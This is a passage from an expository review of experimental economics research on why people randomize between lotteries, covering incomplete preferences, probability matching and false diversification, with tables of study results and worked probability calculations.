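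Changing answers also don't prove that anyone's preferences have gaps. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) considers the objection that people could have a complete ranking and merely fluctuate around it. It replies that the fluctuations aren't purely random, since answers shift systematically with how the question is presented. That is a better argument, but it shows that people are suggestible, which they could be with or without gaps in their preferences.

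### How wide is the region?

If people mix because they are unsure, they should do so over a band of values, not only at one point of indifference. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, measured this band with a modified price list. Each row of an ordinary price list offers the same gamble against a sure sum, which rises from row to row, and the row where a person switches to the sum reveals the certainty equivalent. In the modified list, people wrote a number from 0 to 10 in each row to set their chance of receiving the gamble, so 10 gave them the gamble, 0 gave them the sure sum, and 3 gave them a 30% chance of the gamble. Under expected utility theory, a person should write 10s down to the switching point and 0s after it, with at most one number in between.

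The participants were students at the University of California, Irvine, and Agranov and Ortoleva analyzed the 148 who never chose a dominated option. The table gives the average band for people who mixed in more than one row, first counting every mixture and then only mixtures that gave each option at least a 40% chance.

| Question ($x rises from row to row) | People with a band | Average band | People with a band, 40% or more on each | Average band |
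|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of $20 or nothing, against a sure $x | 72% | $5.30 to $11.90 | 53% | $8.30 to $10.90 |
| Sure $18, against an even chance of $x or nothing | 74% | $28.40 to $44.70 | 56% | $31.60 to $40.10 |
| Even chance of $22 or nothing, against an even chance of $x or $4 | 64% | $15.10 to $19.40 | 51% | $16.50 to $18.60 |

Only 21% of the students had no band in any of the three questions. In the first question, those with a band mixed in about half of the 19 rows.

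These bands are very wide. Suppose a person's utility functions all have the form x to the power a. The gamble on $20 is worth $5.30 if a is 0.52, close to the square-root person, and $11.90 if a is 1.34, which means the person clearly likes risk. If mixing came entirely from disagreement among such functions, the average mixer would have to be unsure enough of their own tastes to consider both attitudes plausible.

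### Why the bands fit two views

We would equally expect the bands from people who like mixtures, provided that their indifference curves bend strongly enough. The following argument shows why mixing alone can't separate the two views. Call a ranking of p over q secure if it survives whenever we mix both lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Such a ranking obeys the independence axiom, so p must be at least as good as every mixture of p and q. Anyone who strictly prefers a mixture of p and q to both therefore has no secure ranking of the two. Agranov and Ortoleva use this to argue that evidence of a taste for mixing is also evidence of incompleteness, at least if secure rankings are the ones people are sure about.

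Other results in the same experiment distinguish the accounts a little better. Cautious expected utility can't explain the first question, where people mixed a gamble with cash, but it might still describe what people do when they can't mix. The students also filled in ordinary price lists, and for 82% of those who could be compared in the first question, the switching point fell inside their band. It tended to fall near the cautious end of the narrower band, where both options got at least 40%. Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that people randomize when they are unsure and choose the safer option if forced to choose. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues had already shown that filling the gaps in an incomplete ranking with the rule "when in doubt, choose certainty" produces cautious expected utility.

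The bands are harder to reconcile with the idea that mixing and the Allais choices have a common source. In the 2017 experiment, students who varied their answers were more prone to Allais-type choices. Here, students who showed more bias towards certainty had fewer and narrower bands, with correlations between −0.17 and −0.28. The correlations are weak, but they should be positive if one form of caution produces both behaviours.

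Agranov and Ortoleva think that noise can't be the main cause, because people's numbers fell smoothly down the list and the bands extended to rows where one option should have been clearly better. The smooth decline is evidence against independent errors in every row, but it is also what we would expect if people used the number to report how often they would choose the gamble. Someone who values the gamble at $8.60 and has logit noise of $1.50 would choose it 90% of the time against $5.30 and 10% of the time against $11.90, with a smooth decline between them. This pattern matches the average band almost exactly. It would be an odd way to answer a question that determines one's pay, but some people may have read the question that way.

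The students' own explanations give limited support to this view. Of the 92 who said they had used numbers between 0 and 10, 56 gave explanations that a research assistant classed as a desire to randomize, such as wanting "a chance at both options", although this could also come from confusing a mixture with a split stake. Only 11 described handing a difficult decision to the computer, and seven said they were indifferent. By contrast, Agranov and Ortoleva report that most answers in Dwenger and colleagues' survey of German university applicants pointed to incomplete preferences, and few to a fear of regret.

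### Unknown odds

Cettolin and Riedl looked for cases where people cannot rank two options, using bets with unknown odds, where we would most expect to find them. Participants chose between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls, and won €15 for drawing their chosen color. The mix in the first urn was known and changed over 21 rows of choices, from all red to all black. Nobody in the room knew the mix in the second. In each row, people could choose either urn or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device picked one for them.

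A person who assigns a single value to the unknown urn can be indifferent in at most one row, since the known urn gets steadily better or worse from row to row. About half of the participants chose the middle answer in more than one row. They may have considered a range of possible odds for the unknown urn and been unable to rank the two urns when the known odds fell inside that range. Or they may have chosen the middle answer because they enjoyed the random pick.

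The published version of Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) includes an experiment designed to distinguish incomplete preferences from a taste for randomizing. About half of the repeated mixers behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third as if they had a taste for randomizing between the two urns, and the rest in a way that fitted both explanations. So perhaps a quarter of all participants showed only incompleteness.

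A control experiment in the 2015 draft is more relevant to choices with known odds. People chose between a gamble and a sure payment, and they hardly ever ticked the middle answer more than once. Their uncertainty seems to have been about the urn, not about their attitude to risk.

An experiment at the University of York supports the same conclusion. Its 77 participants worked through 72 price lists, choosing between a gamble, a sure sum and a third answer, "I am not sure what to choose", which led to a coin toss. They gave the third answer in only 6% of their decisions, and 30 of them never gave it.

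To explain why people mixed so much more in the California price lists, Agranov and Ortoleva suggest that the wording of the third answer put people off, or that an even toss was too crude for them. The second reason explains only part of the difference. In the question about the $20 gamble, 37% of the California students wrote exactly 5 in more than one row, repeatedly choosing an even toss when they could have chosen any other mixture. The wording may matter more, since a person can prefer a toss without being "indifferent" or "not sure". An empty box for a number from 0 to 10 may also have suggested that the experimenters wanted numbers in the middle.

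### Paying to decide

People may also ignore an even toss because they can toss a coin in their heads. In an experiment with 175 students in Dalian, China, Shi and colleagues made the mental toss more expensive than the computer's. Choosing a specific option cost ¥0.10, even after a mental toss, while letting the computer pick was free.

The students faced two bets. The safer one paid ¥24 with a 70% chance and the riskier one ¥80 with a 25% chance, so their expected values were ¥16.80 and ¥20. For each bet, the experimenters searched for the range of sure sums at which the student let the computer choose between the sum and the bet. The width of this range averaged ¥1.35 for the safer bet and ¥4.74 for the riskier one.

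The ¥0.10 fee for avoiding the toss explains some of the width of these ranges. A risk-neutral person with perfectly clear preferences loses, on average, half the gap between the options by accepting a toss, so they should pay the fee only if the gap is more than ¥0.20, which gives a range ¥0.40 wide. The students' ranges were about three times as wide for the safer bet and twelve times as wide for the riskier bet, too wide for the fee alone to explain. The ranges also tended to be wider for students who had reported doubts about more of their choices, though the correlations were only about 0.3.

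The widths of the ranges were 8% and 24% of the bets' expected value. In the California price lists, the comparable figure for the $20 gamble is about 48% if we count people without a band as zero, but it falls to about 9% if we count only even tosses. Much of the width in California therefore came from lopsided mixtures, such as 80:20, which the students in Dalian couldn't choose.

If the ranges reflect gaps in people's rankings, they should predict other choices. Shi and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they had asked the students to value each bet by choosing between it and various sure sums, with no fee or random option. That value should fall within the range, because someone who pays to choose the bet over ¥10 should also choose it when choosing is free. Among the students who had a range, the value fell outside it in 44 of 84 cases for the riskier bet and 10 of 47 for the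 safer bet.

Second, the students chose directly between the two bets nine times, at scattered points in the experiment. If a student's ranges for the two bets don't overlap, one bet is always worth more to them than the other, so they should choose it every time. But 60 of the 119 students whose ranges didn't overlap varied their choices, as did 28 of the 56 whose ranges did. About half of each group varied, so whether the ranges overlapped did not predict who would vary.

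The test is somewhat harsh on the theory, because the search narrowed down the range step by step, and one careless early answer could put the whole range in the wrong place. But carelessness is noise, so anyone who defends the theory this way has to accept that noise explains a good part of what people did.

The experiment was originally designed to explain preference reversals, in which people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. This happened with 43% of the students, and only 5% did the opposite. Gaps in a ranking could produce both kinds of reversal, since any choice is allowed inside a gap, but there is no obvious reason for one kind to be so much more common. When Shi and colleagues simulated students who used the same ranges for choosing and pricing, at most a quarter showed a reversal of either kind, and the common kind was never more than 1.7 times as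 frequent as the other. The simulations came much closer to the students' behaviour when choices and prices followed separate patterns. Being unsure therefore explains only part of the result, because the type of question also pushes people towards a particular answer.

Taken literally, a preference reversal is a cycle in which a person prefers the safer bet to the riskier bet, the riskier bet to a sum of money, and that sum to the safer bet. If one option ranks above another only when several utility functions agree, the ranking can have gaps, where two options are left unranked, but it cannot have cycles. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both gaps and cycles in experimental data. Theorists have shown that a model with both is possible, but nobody has yet written one in the form that standard models of risk use, or tested it.

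### Four stories compared by fit

The York experiment compared four explanations of the coin toss by fitting each to every person's choices. In the first, the person has bent indifference curves and a risk attitude that changes from question to question. In the second, the person knows which option is best but sometimes ticks the wrong box. The third is a version of imprecise preferences, in which people can't tell which of two options they prefer unless the difference in utility exceeds some threshold. In the fourth, people gain a little extra utility from handing over the decision. The threshold explanation fitted best for 38 people, bent indifference curves for 33, and the other two explanations for six in total.

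The results seem to support uncertainty and a taste for mixtures about equally, but they are a weak test of either. Thirty people never chose the coin toss, so their answers can't show why others did, and at least 24 of them must be among the 71 people whose choices the two leading explanations fit best. The comparison was also uneven. The model with bent curves did not allow for mistakes in rows where one option dominated, so the analysis left out those rows for that model alone. They made up about an eighth of each person's answers and were the easiest to predict.

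### Offering people their own mixtures

Adeney's experiment comes closest to testing the competing explanations directly. It divided 900 online participants equally among three versions, each with two parts of twelve questions. In the first part, people mixed two lotteries, which both paid between $8 and $18 and had an expected value of about $12 or $14. In the second part, they could mix one of their own earlier mixtures with one of the lotteries it came from. One group set the weights with a slider that had 11 positions. A second group used the same slider but learned before the second part that each question would include a "preferred lottery" from the first. The third group answered each question ten times in a row, and the share of answers for each lottery set its weight in the mixture.

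The accounts make different predictions about the second part. A person who built a mixture because it was the best one available should now choose it outright. A noisy chooser who gave A 70% against B probably prefers A to B, and hence also A to the mixture, which contains some B. They should then give A more than half of the weight again. Adeney assumes that an unsure person would rather not answer either question. People could skip any question and instead receive a random mixture of the two lotteries, without seeing the mixture in advance.

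Adeney excluded 224 people, mostly for failing comprehension questions, and classified every mixture that the remaining participants built in the first part and answered a question about in the second. Some answers fit both accounts, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| | Slider | Slider, told about their mixtures | Ten answers in a row | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fits a taste for the mixture | 14.8% | 23.7% | 11.4% | 18.2% |
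| Fits noisy choice | 75.7% | 75.7% | 78.4% | 59.6% |
| Fits neither | 20.2% | 18.4% | 19.0% | 32.3% |

Adeney concludes that noisy choice is the main cause of mixing and that there is significant evidence against a preference for mixing. But these conclusions depend on how easy each test was to pass, and the last column shows that someone who moved the slider at random would have passed the noise test six times in ten.

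The noise test is easy to pass partly because of ties. An answer passed automatically if the person gave exactly half the weight to each lottery in either part. About 30% of the mixtures in the first part were even splits, so with people's real first-part weights, random answers in the second part would have passed 68% of the time. A fairer comparison drops the ties and measures how often people who leaned one way in the first part leaned the same way in the second. The figures, calculated from Adeney's breakdown of the answers, are 60%, 61% and 65% in the three versions, compared with 50% by chance, so people's leanings are real but not very steady. Adeney also tested a stricter prediction, that people should give less extreme weights in the second part because the mixture is closer in value to either lottery than the lotteries are to each other. Between 28% and 34% of the answers met it,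 compared with 23% to 29% of random ones.

The test for a taste for mixtures is much stricter. To pass, people had to put at least 90% of the weight on their own mixture. Suppose someone's ideal is 60% A and 40% B, but they set the slider two notches off, at 40% A. When they see this mixture next to A, they can get back to roughly 60:40 by giving A a weight of about 30%. This gives them the mixture they wanted, but they fail the test. Worse, they pass the noise test, because they gave A less than half the weight both times.

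For some mixtures, people answered two questions in the second part, one asking them to choose between the mixture and A and the other between the mixture and B. A person who likes the mixture best should choose it both times. People did so in only 9% to 10% of these cases, but random answers would have produced this pattern only about 3% of the time.

Adeney's results give the least support to the view that people mix because they cannot tell which option they prefer. People skipped 8.7% of the first-part questions with the slider, 8.1% when they also learned about their mixtures, and 13.4% when they gave ten answers in a row. Adeney predicted that people who skipped a question would nearly always skip the related one too, but with the slider they answered it 76% of the time. They still skipped it more often than people who had not skipped the first question, 24% of the time against 6%.

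But skipping is a poor measure of uncertainty. As Adeney says, people generally like to answer the questions they get, and many dislike an unseen substitute, so the skipping rates are probably a lower bound on uncertainty. The analysis also excluded the few people who skipped every question in one of the parts. A more basic problem is that the test measures uncertainty only among people who declined to mix, while the theory is meant to explain why people mix. Someone who sets the slider to 50:50 because they can't decide between two lotteries counts as a noisy chooser, and 50:50 was the most common mixture.

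## The view that mixing is a mistake: probability matching and false diversification

People also split their choices when there is nothing to be unsure about. Suppose a wheel comes up red 70% of the time and white 30% of the time, and every correct guess pays $1. Someone who always bets on red wins 70% of the time. Probability matchers instead bet on red about seven times in ten. They win 70% of their bets on red and 30% of their bets on white, so their overall chance of winning is

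0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58.

Over 100 spins, matching costs $12 on average. If the likelier color has probability p, matching lowers the chance of winning by (1 − p)(2p − 1). The loss is zero when p is 0.5 or 1, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 0.75, a value experimenters often use.

On the error view, matchers want as many correct guesses as possible but are wrong about how to get them. If so, they should match less once they understand the problem, and they should want to take back their bets on white when someone explains it. We wouldn't expect either from a person who likes the mixture for its own sake.

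### From flashing lights to five envelopes

Psychologists studied matching long before economists did, and Agranov and colleagues list experiments going back to 1939. In the usual version, people predicted which of two lights would come on next, a hundred times or more. They were not told the odds and had to learn them by watching. Over time, they tended to predict each light about as often as it came on.

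Learning theorists of the 1950s expected this. In their simplest model, each appearance of the red light moves the person's probability r of predicting red a fraction θ of the way towards 1. Each appearance of the white light moves it the same fraction of the way towards 0. If red comes on with probability p, the average change is

p × θ(1 − r) − (1 − p) × θr = θ(p − r),

which is zero only when r equals p. A learner of this kind ends up matching without ever asking which strategy pays better, and money doesn't appear in the formula at all.

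Sidney Siegel thought that money should affect how people make predictions. In a 1959 experiment by Siegel and Goldstein, people predicted which of two lights would come on, and one came on 75% of the time. One group earned nothing, another won five cents for each correct prediction, and a third won five cents when right and lost five cents when wrong. Late in the 300 trials, the unpaid group predicted the likelier light about 75% of the time, the group with rewards about 86%, and the group that could also lose money about 95%.

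Siegel's idea that people get some utility from varying their guesses fits these figures well. If this utility is quadratic, the share of predictions for the likelier light exceeds one half by an amount proportional to the difference in value between a right and a wrong guess. That excess was 25 percentage points without money and 36 with the reward, so the reward added 11. The penalty doubles the money at stake, so it should add another 11 and bring the share to 97%, close to the 95% that Siegel and Goldstein observed. But the experiment doesn't establish why matching responds to money. People who value options noisily would also mix less as the stakes rose, and so would people who think harder when an error costs more.

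Money doesn't eliminate matching, though. Some researchers rarely see matching when they pay for correct guesses, according to Vecon Lab's *Probability Matching Experiment*, a program for running the classic task. But Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, paid students 50 cents for each correct guess about 20 marbles from a bag that was about three-quarters one color. Of the 102 students whose answers they analyzed, 46 matched exactly and 14 always guessed the likelier color. Much of the difference from Siegel and Goldstein's results is probably because their subjects saw the result of every guess over hundreds of trials, while these students got no feedback on their 20 guesses.

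Rubinstein (2002), in *Irrational diversification in multiple decision problems*, told participants the odds, so they did not have to learn them. Economics students at Tel Aviv University, all of whom had taken statistics, imagined a deck of 100 cards: 36 green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 brown. Someone draws five cards and seals each in its own envelope, and each correct guess of a card's color wins a prize. Guessing green five times gives 1.8 correct guesses on average. About 30% of the students matched the odds by guessing green twice and each other color once, which gives an average of 1.36.

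Rubinstein then changed the story while keeping the task of making five choices, each of which either succeeds or fails.

| Problem | Number of students | Gave the same answer throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the colors in five envelopes | 50 and 74 | 42% and 38% |
| The same, but only one envelope, already selected, can win | 49 and 46 | 61% and 43% |
| Guess the second major of five random economics students (no odds given) | 65 and 41 | 28% and 7% |
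| Choose burgundy or black shirts for five men (no odds given) | 48 | 8% |
| Choose which of four gates to film on each of five days, to catch messengers | 50 | 70% |

The four gates had the same odds as the four colors, so someone who cares only about the final probabilities of success should treat the two problems alike. Noise in valuing those probabilities does not obviously explain a difference of about 30 points. The wording seems to change how people approach the problem. Rubinstein suggests that when people plan a series of actions, their preference for a simple plan favors always choosing the same gate.

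Most of these students were not paid for their answers, and the classes differed from problem to problem, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Rubinstein acknowledged this, but doubted that a few dollars would have made students take the task much more seriously.

### Expecting white to be due

One possible explanation for the error is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of reds, white is due. People who believe this understand that they should bet on the likelier color. If outcomes really did balance out over short runs, switching to white after five reds would be right.

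Some people see patterns in random events. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, had 82 volunteers guess 200 times whether a picture of Angelina Jolie or Brad Pitt would appear next. The program chose the picture at random, showing one of the two 70% of the time. Of the 75 people whose data they kept, 44% reported having found a pattern. One explained that "If we picked her too many times, Brad was introduced as a counter-pick". This error also harms investment choices. In the experiment in *Portfolio Diversification* (Filiz, Nahmer and colleagues), people chose the best portfolio structure only 37.7% of the time, largely because they read patterns into past random events.

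But the gambler's fallacy requires a series of outcomes, and people mix without one. Agranov and colleagues found just as much mixing when a single ball settled all twenty bets. Rubinstein asked 56 students to meet a friend who would enter a mall through one of four gates, with known probabilities of up to 32%. They could wait at one gate or pick one at random, using probabilities they set themselves. Although there was only one meeting, 28% chose to randomize in proportion to the given odds. The question listed randomizing as an option, which may have suggested the idea. The result also counts against boredom as an explanation, since the students faced only one choice.

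### Guesses that look like the real thing

A person may instead write down a set of guesses that looks like a typical result. Suppose a wheel comes up red 60% of the time and white the rest, and someone has to guess five spins in advance. The most common result is three reds and two whites, which comes up 35% of the time, while five reds comes up only 8% of the time. Someone who guesses three reds and two whites has picked the most likely mix of colors but doesn't know which spins will be white. There are ten possible orders, each with a probability of 3.5%, less than half that of five reds. They will get 2.6 guesses right on average, compared with 3 for someone who always guesses red.

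Rubinstein proposes a version of this account in which people imagine a representative outcome and then choose the best response to it. Koehler and James propose another, in which people replace a hard question (how many times should I guess red?) with an easier one (how many reds do I expect?). Both versions explain why people match the odds so closely, whereas a general liking for variety would explain only why they mix. In the shirt problem, the students estimated how many men would prefer each color, and 80% of those who chose a mixture of shirts chose proportions within ten percentage points of their own estimates.

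If people respond to a typical outcome, they should match less when only one guess can count, because the typical outcome is then a single green card. Rubinstein predicted this, but the results were mixed. In a graduate class, 61% guessed green throughout, but in an undergraduate class only 43% did, about the same as when every envelope paid.

### Looking for patterns

Matching could also result from a sensible search for patterns. Someone who suspects that the lights follow a rule, and tries to use it to predict them, will sometimes guess white. If they find a perfect rule, they will guess white exactly as often as white appears. Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) found that people who matched when the sequence was random were better at spotting a pattern when there was one, and argued that matching may be smart.

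Koehler and James tested whether people probability match because they are looking for patterns. Some students saw 40 marbles come out of a bag one by one, while others learned only that 30 had been of one color and 10 of the other. In each group, some then guessed the colors of 20 new marbles one at a time, and others stated only how many times they would guess each color. Students who got only totals and gave only totals could neither see a pattern nor use one. Under this explanation they should have matched less, but the four combinations didn't differ significantly.

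In a second study, in which 123 psychology students took part for course credit, exact matching was most common among those who gave only totals, who made up 24 of the 46 exact matchers. This may be partly because writing "15 and 5" is easier than keeping count over 20 separate guesses. Even so, many people match when there is no pattern to look for.

Searching for a pattern is also a poor reason to bet on white. In these tasks, any feedback people get about outcomes doesn't depend on their guesses, so they can look for patterns while always betting on red. Betting on white makes sense only after they find a rule that predicts it.

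### The first strategy that comes to mind

Koehler and James favor a simpler explanation, that people think of matching immediately but need some thought to come up with always guessing the same color. If so, many matchers should recognize the better strategy when they see it described. After the task, the students read about hypothetical players who had each used a different strategy and ranked them by expected winnings.

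| | Paid study (102 students) | Course-credit study (121 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessed the likelier color | 14 | 11 |
| Ranked always guessing it above matching | 50 | 55 |
| Exact matchers who ranked it above matching | 18 of 46 | 15 of 46 |
| Students who always guessed it but ranked matching higher | 1 of 14 | 1 of 11 |

Far more students recognized the better strategy than had used it, and hardly anyone moved the other way. However, most of the exact matchers in both studies still ranked matching higher when they saw the two strategies side by side. They believed that matching paid better, so their choice can't be explained by a failure to think of the alternative, and their error is harder to correct.

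A person could also know that always guessing the same color pays more, yet match because they get some pleasure from varying their guesses, and have nothing to regret. The 18 matchers who recognized the better-paid strategy are therefore weaker evidence of error than they seem, while the 28 who didn't were wrong about the odds of winning.

### Hedging a single bet

Economists have focused most on false diversification, in which people spread their bets as if they were building a portfolio. In Rubinstein's problems, spreading guesses can't help, even though all five guesses pay, and it makes the worst outcome more likely. On a wheel that comes up red 60% of the time and white otherwise, someone who guesses red five times gets all five wrong 1.0% of the time, compared with 2.3% for someone who guesses three reds and two whites.

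In *Probabilities vs Money*, Loomes (1998) gave people two tasks with a similar structure, one with payoffs in money and the other with payoffs in chances of winning a fixed sum. A risk-averse person has reason to hedge in the first task but not in the second. Most theories therefore predict that most risk-averse people will behave quite differently in the two tasks, but Loomes found that they didn't.

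Rubinstein describes a task in which people divided 20 green and 20 white balls between two bags, with 20 balls in each. The experimenter would choose bag A with probability 0.65 or bag B with probability 0.35 and draw one ball from it. People won a prize if the ball was green. Putting all the green balls in bag A gives a 65% chance of winning, but fewer than 15% did so. The vast majority put 12 to 14 green balls there. Putting in 13, which is exactly 65% of the 20, lowers the chance of winning to 54.5%.

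In a 2008 working paper on false diversification, Kfir Eliaz and Guillaume Fréchette reported that people even paid to spread a prize over more states of the world, although this left the distribution of their winnings the same. This is like holding five tickets in a raffle of twenty and paying extra for numbers scattered from 1 to 20 instead of numbers 1 to 5. Expected utility theory can't explain the payment, and neither can theories in which people mix because they prefer the final probabilities, since those probabilities don't change.

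Apparent variety alone seems to make people feel safer. According to *The perceived diversity heuristic* (2009), people judge the risk of a pool of prospects by how diverse its sources look, and they diversify too much when the sources are merely more numerous or more distinct from each other. In a 2006 article on decisions that cover many trials at once, Chen and Corter likewise found cases in which people preferred mixing two gambles to playing either one throughout.

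Zhou (2024), in *Three Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, directly tested whether people mix because they see a hedge. Subjects divided tickets between two options, and the experimenter paid one ticket chosen at random. Option A succeeded in three of four equally likely states and option B in only one. In the usual design, B succeeds exactly when A fails, so a few tickets on B look like insurance. In the alternative design, B succeeds only in a state where A also succeeds, so tickets on B provide no insurance. As with bets B and C in the cage with twenty balls, the odds are the same in both designs.

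In the usual design, 65% of choices were mixtures. People were on average 16.5% less likely to mix, and 10.8% less likely to match exactly, when the two options succeeded together more often. To check whether people were responding only to the look of the table, Zhou showed another group tables that varied in the same way, but used separate draws to determine the outcomes of A and B. The layout made no difference to this group's choices.

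Of the subjects who saw the correlation vary, 65% mixed in some tasks and chose only the better option in others, and Zhou reports that most of these were responding to the correlation. Another 17.5% always put every ticket on the better option, and 17.5% mixed in a way that didn't depend on the correlation. The published version, *Does correlation matter in probability matching?* (2024), attributes the randomizing of a "vast majority" of people to misperceived hedging. That goes a little beyond the data, because the average effect of the correlation is modest compared with the amount of mixing, and people who knew that the outcomes were independent mixed slightly more than the hedging account predicts.

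People who respond to correlation aren't necessarily mistaken, either. As Zhou notes, they may expect to regret putting every ticket on A if the one state in which only B succeeds comes up. Someone who splits their tickets to limit that regret can still understand the odds. To distinguish regret from a false hedge, an experimenter would have to test whether people still want to split after learning that only one ticket pays and how much splitting lowers their expected winnings.

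### What makes people stop

If matching is a mistake, people should match less when something leads them to think again. Several studies have found this:

- **Choosing from a list.** Gal and Baron (1996) described four strategies for betting on a die with four red faces and two green ones, and 60–75% of people picked the best. Only about 40% of Rubinstein's students found it for themselves in the envelope problem.
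- **Advising someone else.** Fantino and Esfandiari (2002) found that people matched less when they had to recommend a strategy to another person. Kogler and Kühberger (2007) got a similar result by telling people to think like a statistician.
- **Feedback.** Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) compared people's earnings with what the best strategy would have earned. People moved towards that strategy, but it took many hundreds of trials before most of them were using it.
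- **Deciding in groups.** Schulze and Newell (2016) had small groups discuss the problem and decide together, and matching nearly disappeared. Thinking longer alone didn't help.

Sautua (2020), in *When diversification clashes with the reinforcement heuristic*, found that the vast majority of people diversified between two simple gambles when they knew nothing of past results, but only a minority did so after learning that one gamble had done better than the other. This drop may have little to do with understanding, because someone who simply copies whatever won last time would also stop diversifying.

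Training in probability is a less reliable remedy. Koehler and James report that matchers scored lower than consistent guessers on the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. But Rubinstein's students mixed even though they had studied statistics, and in Lo and colleagues' experiment, people who had taken a class in probability or statistics randomized more than those who hadn't. People who thought they had found a pattern also randomized more. Lo and colleagues suspect that those with training were trying to beat the game.

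All these interventions are weakened as evidence because participants can tell which answer the experimenter prefers when the experimenter describes a better strategy or measures them against it. Rubinstein says that students realize their mistake once he has explained the problem, but students often agree with a professor. A better test would let people judge their own choices by rules they had accepted beforehand.

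*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) tested whether people regard their violations of standard choice rules as mistakes. Participants first said, with money at stake, which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, including the rule against choosing a dominated lottery. They then chose between lotteries, and the experimenters showed them where their choices had broken their own rules. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, or leave the conflict alone. Many kept the rule and changed the choices, which means that many violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. But some dropped the rule or left the conflict in place, so we can't assume that every violation is a mistake.

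### When matching makes sense

Matching can be the best policy for a population even though it is bad for each member. Brennan and Lo (2011), in *The Origin of Behavior*, imagine creatures that live for one period and choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. In one version of the example, from Lo and colleagues, conditions are good 70% of the time, and *a* then produces three offspring while *b* produces none. The rest of the time, *b* produces three and *a* produces none. All creatures in a generation face the same conditions, and offspring inherit their parent's probability *f* of choosing *a*.

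A creature that always chooses a has 2.1 offspring on average, more than any other. But its whole line dies out in the first bad generation, and has only a 3% chance of lasting ten. A large line of creatures that choose a with probability f multiplies by 3f in a good generation and by 3(1 − f) in a bad one. Its long-run growth per generation is therefore

(3f)^0.7 × (3(1 − f))^0.3,

which is largest at f = 0.7, where the creatures match the odds.

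The result depends on the creatures sharing the same risk. If each creature met good or bad conditions independently, a large line would grow at its average rate, and the best policy would be to choose *a* every time. The table shows how much a line multiplies per generation in the long run.

| Probability of choosing a | Everyone faces the same conditions | Each creature faces its own |
|---|---|---|
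| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 70% | 1.63 | 1.74 |
| 90% | 1.40 | 1.98 |
| 100% | 0 (dies out) | 2.10 |

Each creature has to randomize its own choice. If 70% always chose a and 30% always chose b, the first bad generation would wipe out every line that chose a, and the first good generation would wipe out every line that chose b.

Lo and colleagues tested the theory with the pictures of film stars. One group earned two virtual dollars for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one, as in the example. A second group earned two for a correct guess and one for a wrong one. If the second group's payoffs were offspring, no line would die out from a wrong choice, and always choosing the likelier option would give the fastest growth. The theory therefore predicts that the second group would randomize less, and it did (p = 0.022, one-sided test). Noisy valuation predicts that the second group would vary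 their guesses more, because the difference in payoff between a correct and a wrong guess was half as large for them.

The support is still thin, because the test covered only 75 people and the effect appeared only among those who reported using a strategy. The median person guessed 64.5% of the pictures correctly, which corresponds to choosing the likelier star about 86% of the time. Someone who matched would average 58%. Most people therefore fell between matching and always choosing the likelier star, even in the group that was expected to match.

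Even if the theory is right about why people might have inherited the habit, it doesn't make matching a good way to bet in a laboratory. The draws there are independent from person to person, and *An evolutionary model of bounded rationality and intelligence* finds that independent risks generally favor risk-neutral behavior in creatures without intelligence. Lo and colleagues accept this, and suggest that people apply preferences formed under shared risks to a situation those preferences don't suit, which would still make matching a mistake.

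If mixing is an inherited reflex, it should also depend little on the story used to present the odds. But about 40% of Rubinstein's students always chose the most likely color when they guessed the colors of cards in envelopes, while 70% always chose the most likely gate when they had the same odds and were deciding where to put a camera.

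## Mixing when one lottery is dominated

Rubinstein found that the story used to present a set of odds can change how many people mix. Agranov and colleagues tested whether someone who mixes in one setting also mixes in others. They gave the same 84 students a series of bets, choices between a gamble and cash, and games against other people. In many of these questions one option dominated the other, so mixing lowered a student's chance of the larger prize.

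### Bets, cash and games

Six questions used the pair of bets from the cage, with the better bet's chance of paying $25 set at 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 or 0.80. Six others offered a choice between the better bet and a sure $15. Students made twenty picks in each question, and only one pick could pay. Agranov and colleagues counted a student as mixing in a question only if the student picked each option at least three times, which allows for one or two mistakes.

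In the games, students faced the same odds while playing matching pennies. One player chooses up or down and the other chooses left or right. The first player wins $25 if the choices are up and left or down and right, and $5 otherwise. Students played as the first player against twenty earlier participants, after learning that either 11 or 16 of them had chosen left. Choosing up is then the same gamble as the better bet with a 0.55 or 0.80 chance of $25.

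Students also played against others in the room, whose choices they had to guess. One game was matching pennies and the other resembled the choice between a gamble and a sure $15. In matching pennies, someone who thinks an opponent is equally likely to choose left or right loses nothing by mixing. To break this indifference, the experimenters gave each student a hint about one opponent's choice and let them play again. The hint was correct 55% of the time. Only students who mixed both before and after the hint counted as mixers.

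In each of the four settings, between 64% and 76% of the students mixed in at least one question. The share was lowest, at 64%, for the dominated bets. Largely the same students mixed each time, with 52% mixing in all four settings and 17% in none. Only 2% mixed when neither option dominated but never when one did.

That 2% is hard to reconcile with theories in which people like the mixture itself. Under cautious expected utility, for example, people may mix when neither option dominates but never when one does. If such theories were right, most mixers should have shown this pattern, but only about two students did.

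On average, students who mixed came close to probability matching. When the better bet had a 0.55 chance of paying $25, they chose it 11.6 times out of 20, and when the chance was 0.80, they chose it 15.5 times. Exact matching would give 11 and 16. Fewer students mixed as the better bet's advantage grew.

Mixing also cost money in the questions with a dominated bet, where mixers could expect to earn $17.14 and everyone else $18.35. Always picking the better bet would have earned $18.50 on average over the six questions, so mixers lost about as much as if they had put four of every twenty picks on the worse bet. In the questions with a sure $15, mixers could expect $16.43 and the others $16.58, which is not a significant difference.

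Students mixed more in games than in bets with the same odds. Among students whose beliefs about their opponents in the room matched the odds in one of the bets, 68% mixed in matching pennies and 49% mixed in that bet. Agranov and colleagues know of no theory that predicts this, but suggest that people may randomize more when they don't know the odds. That can't be the whole reason, because students also mixed more in the games against past players, where they knew exactly how many had chosen left.

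### One ball for all twenty picks

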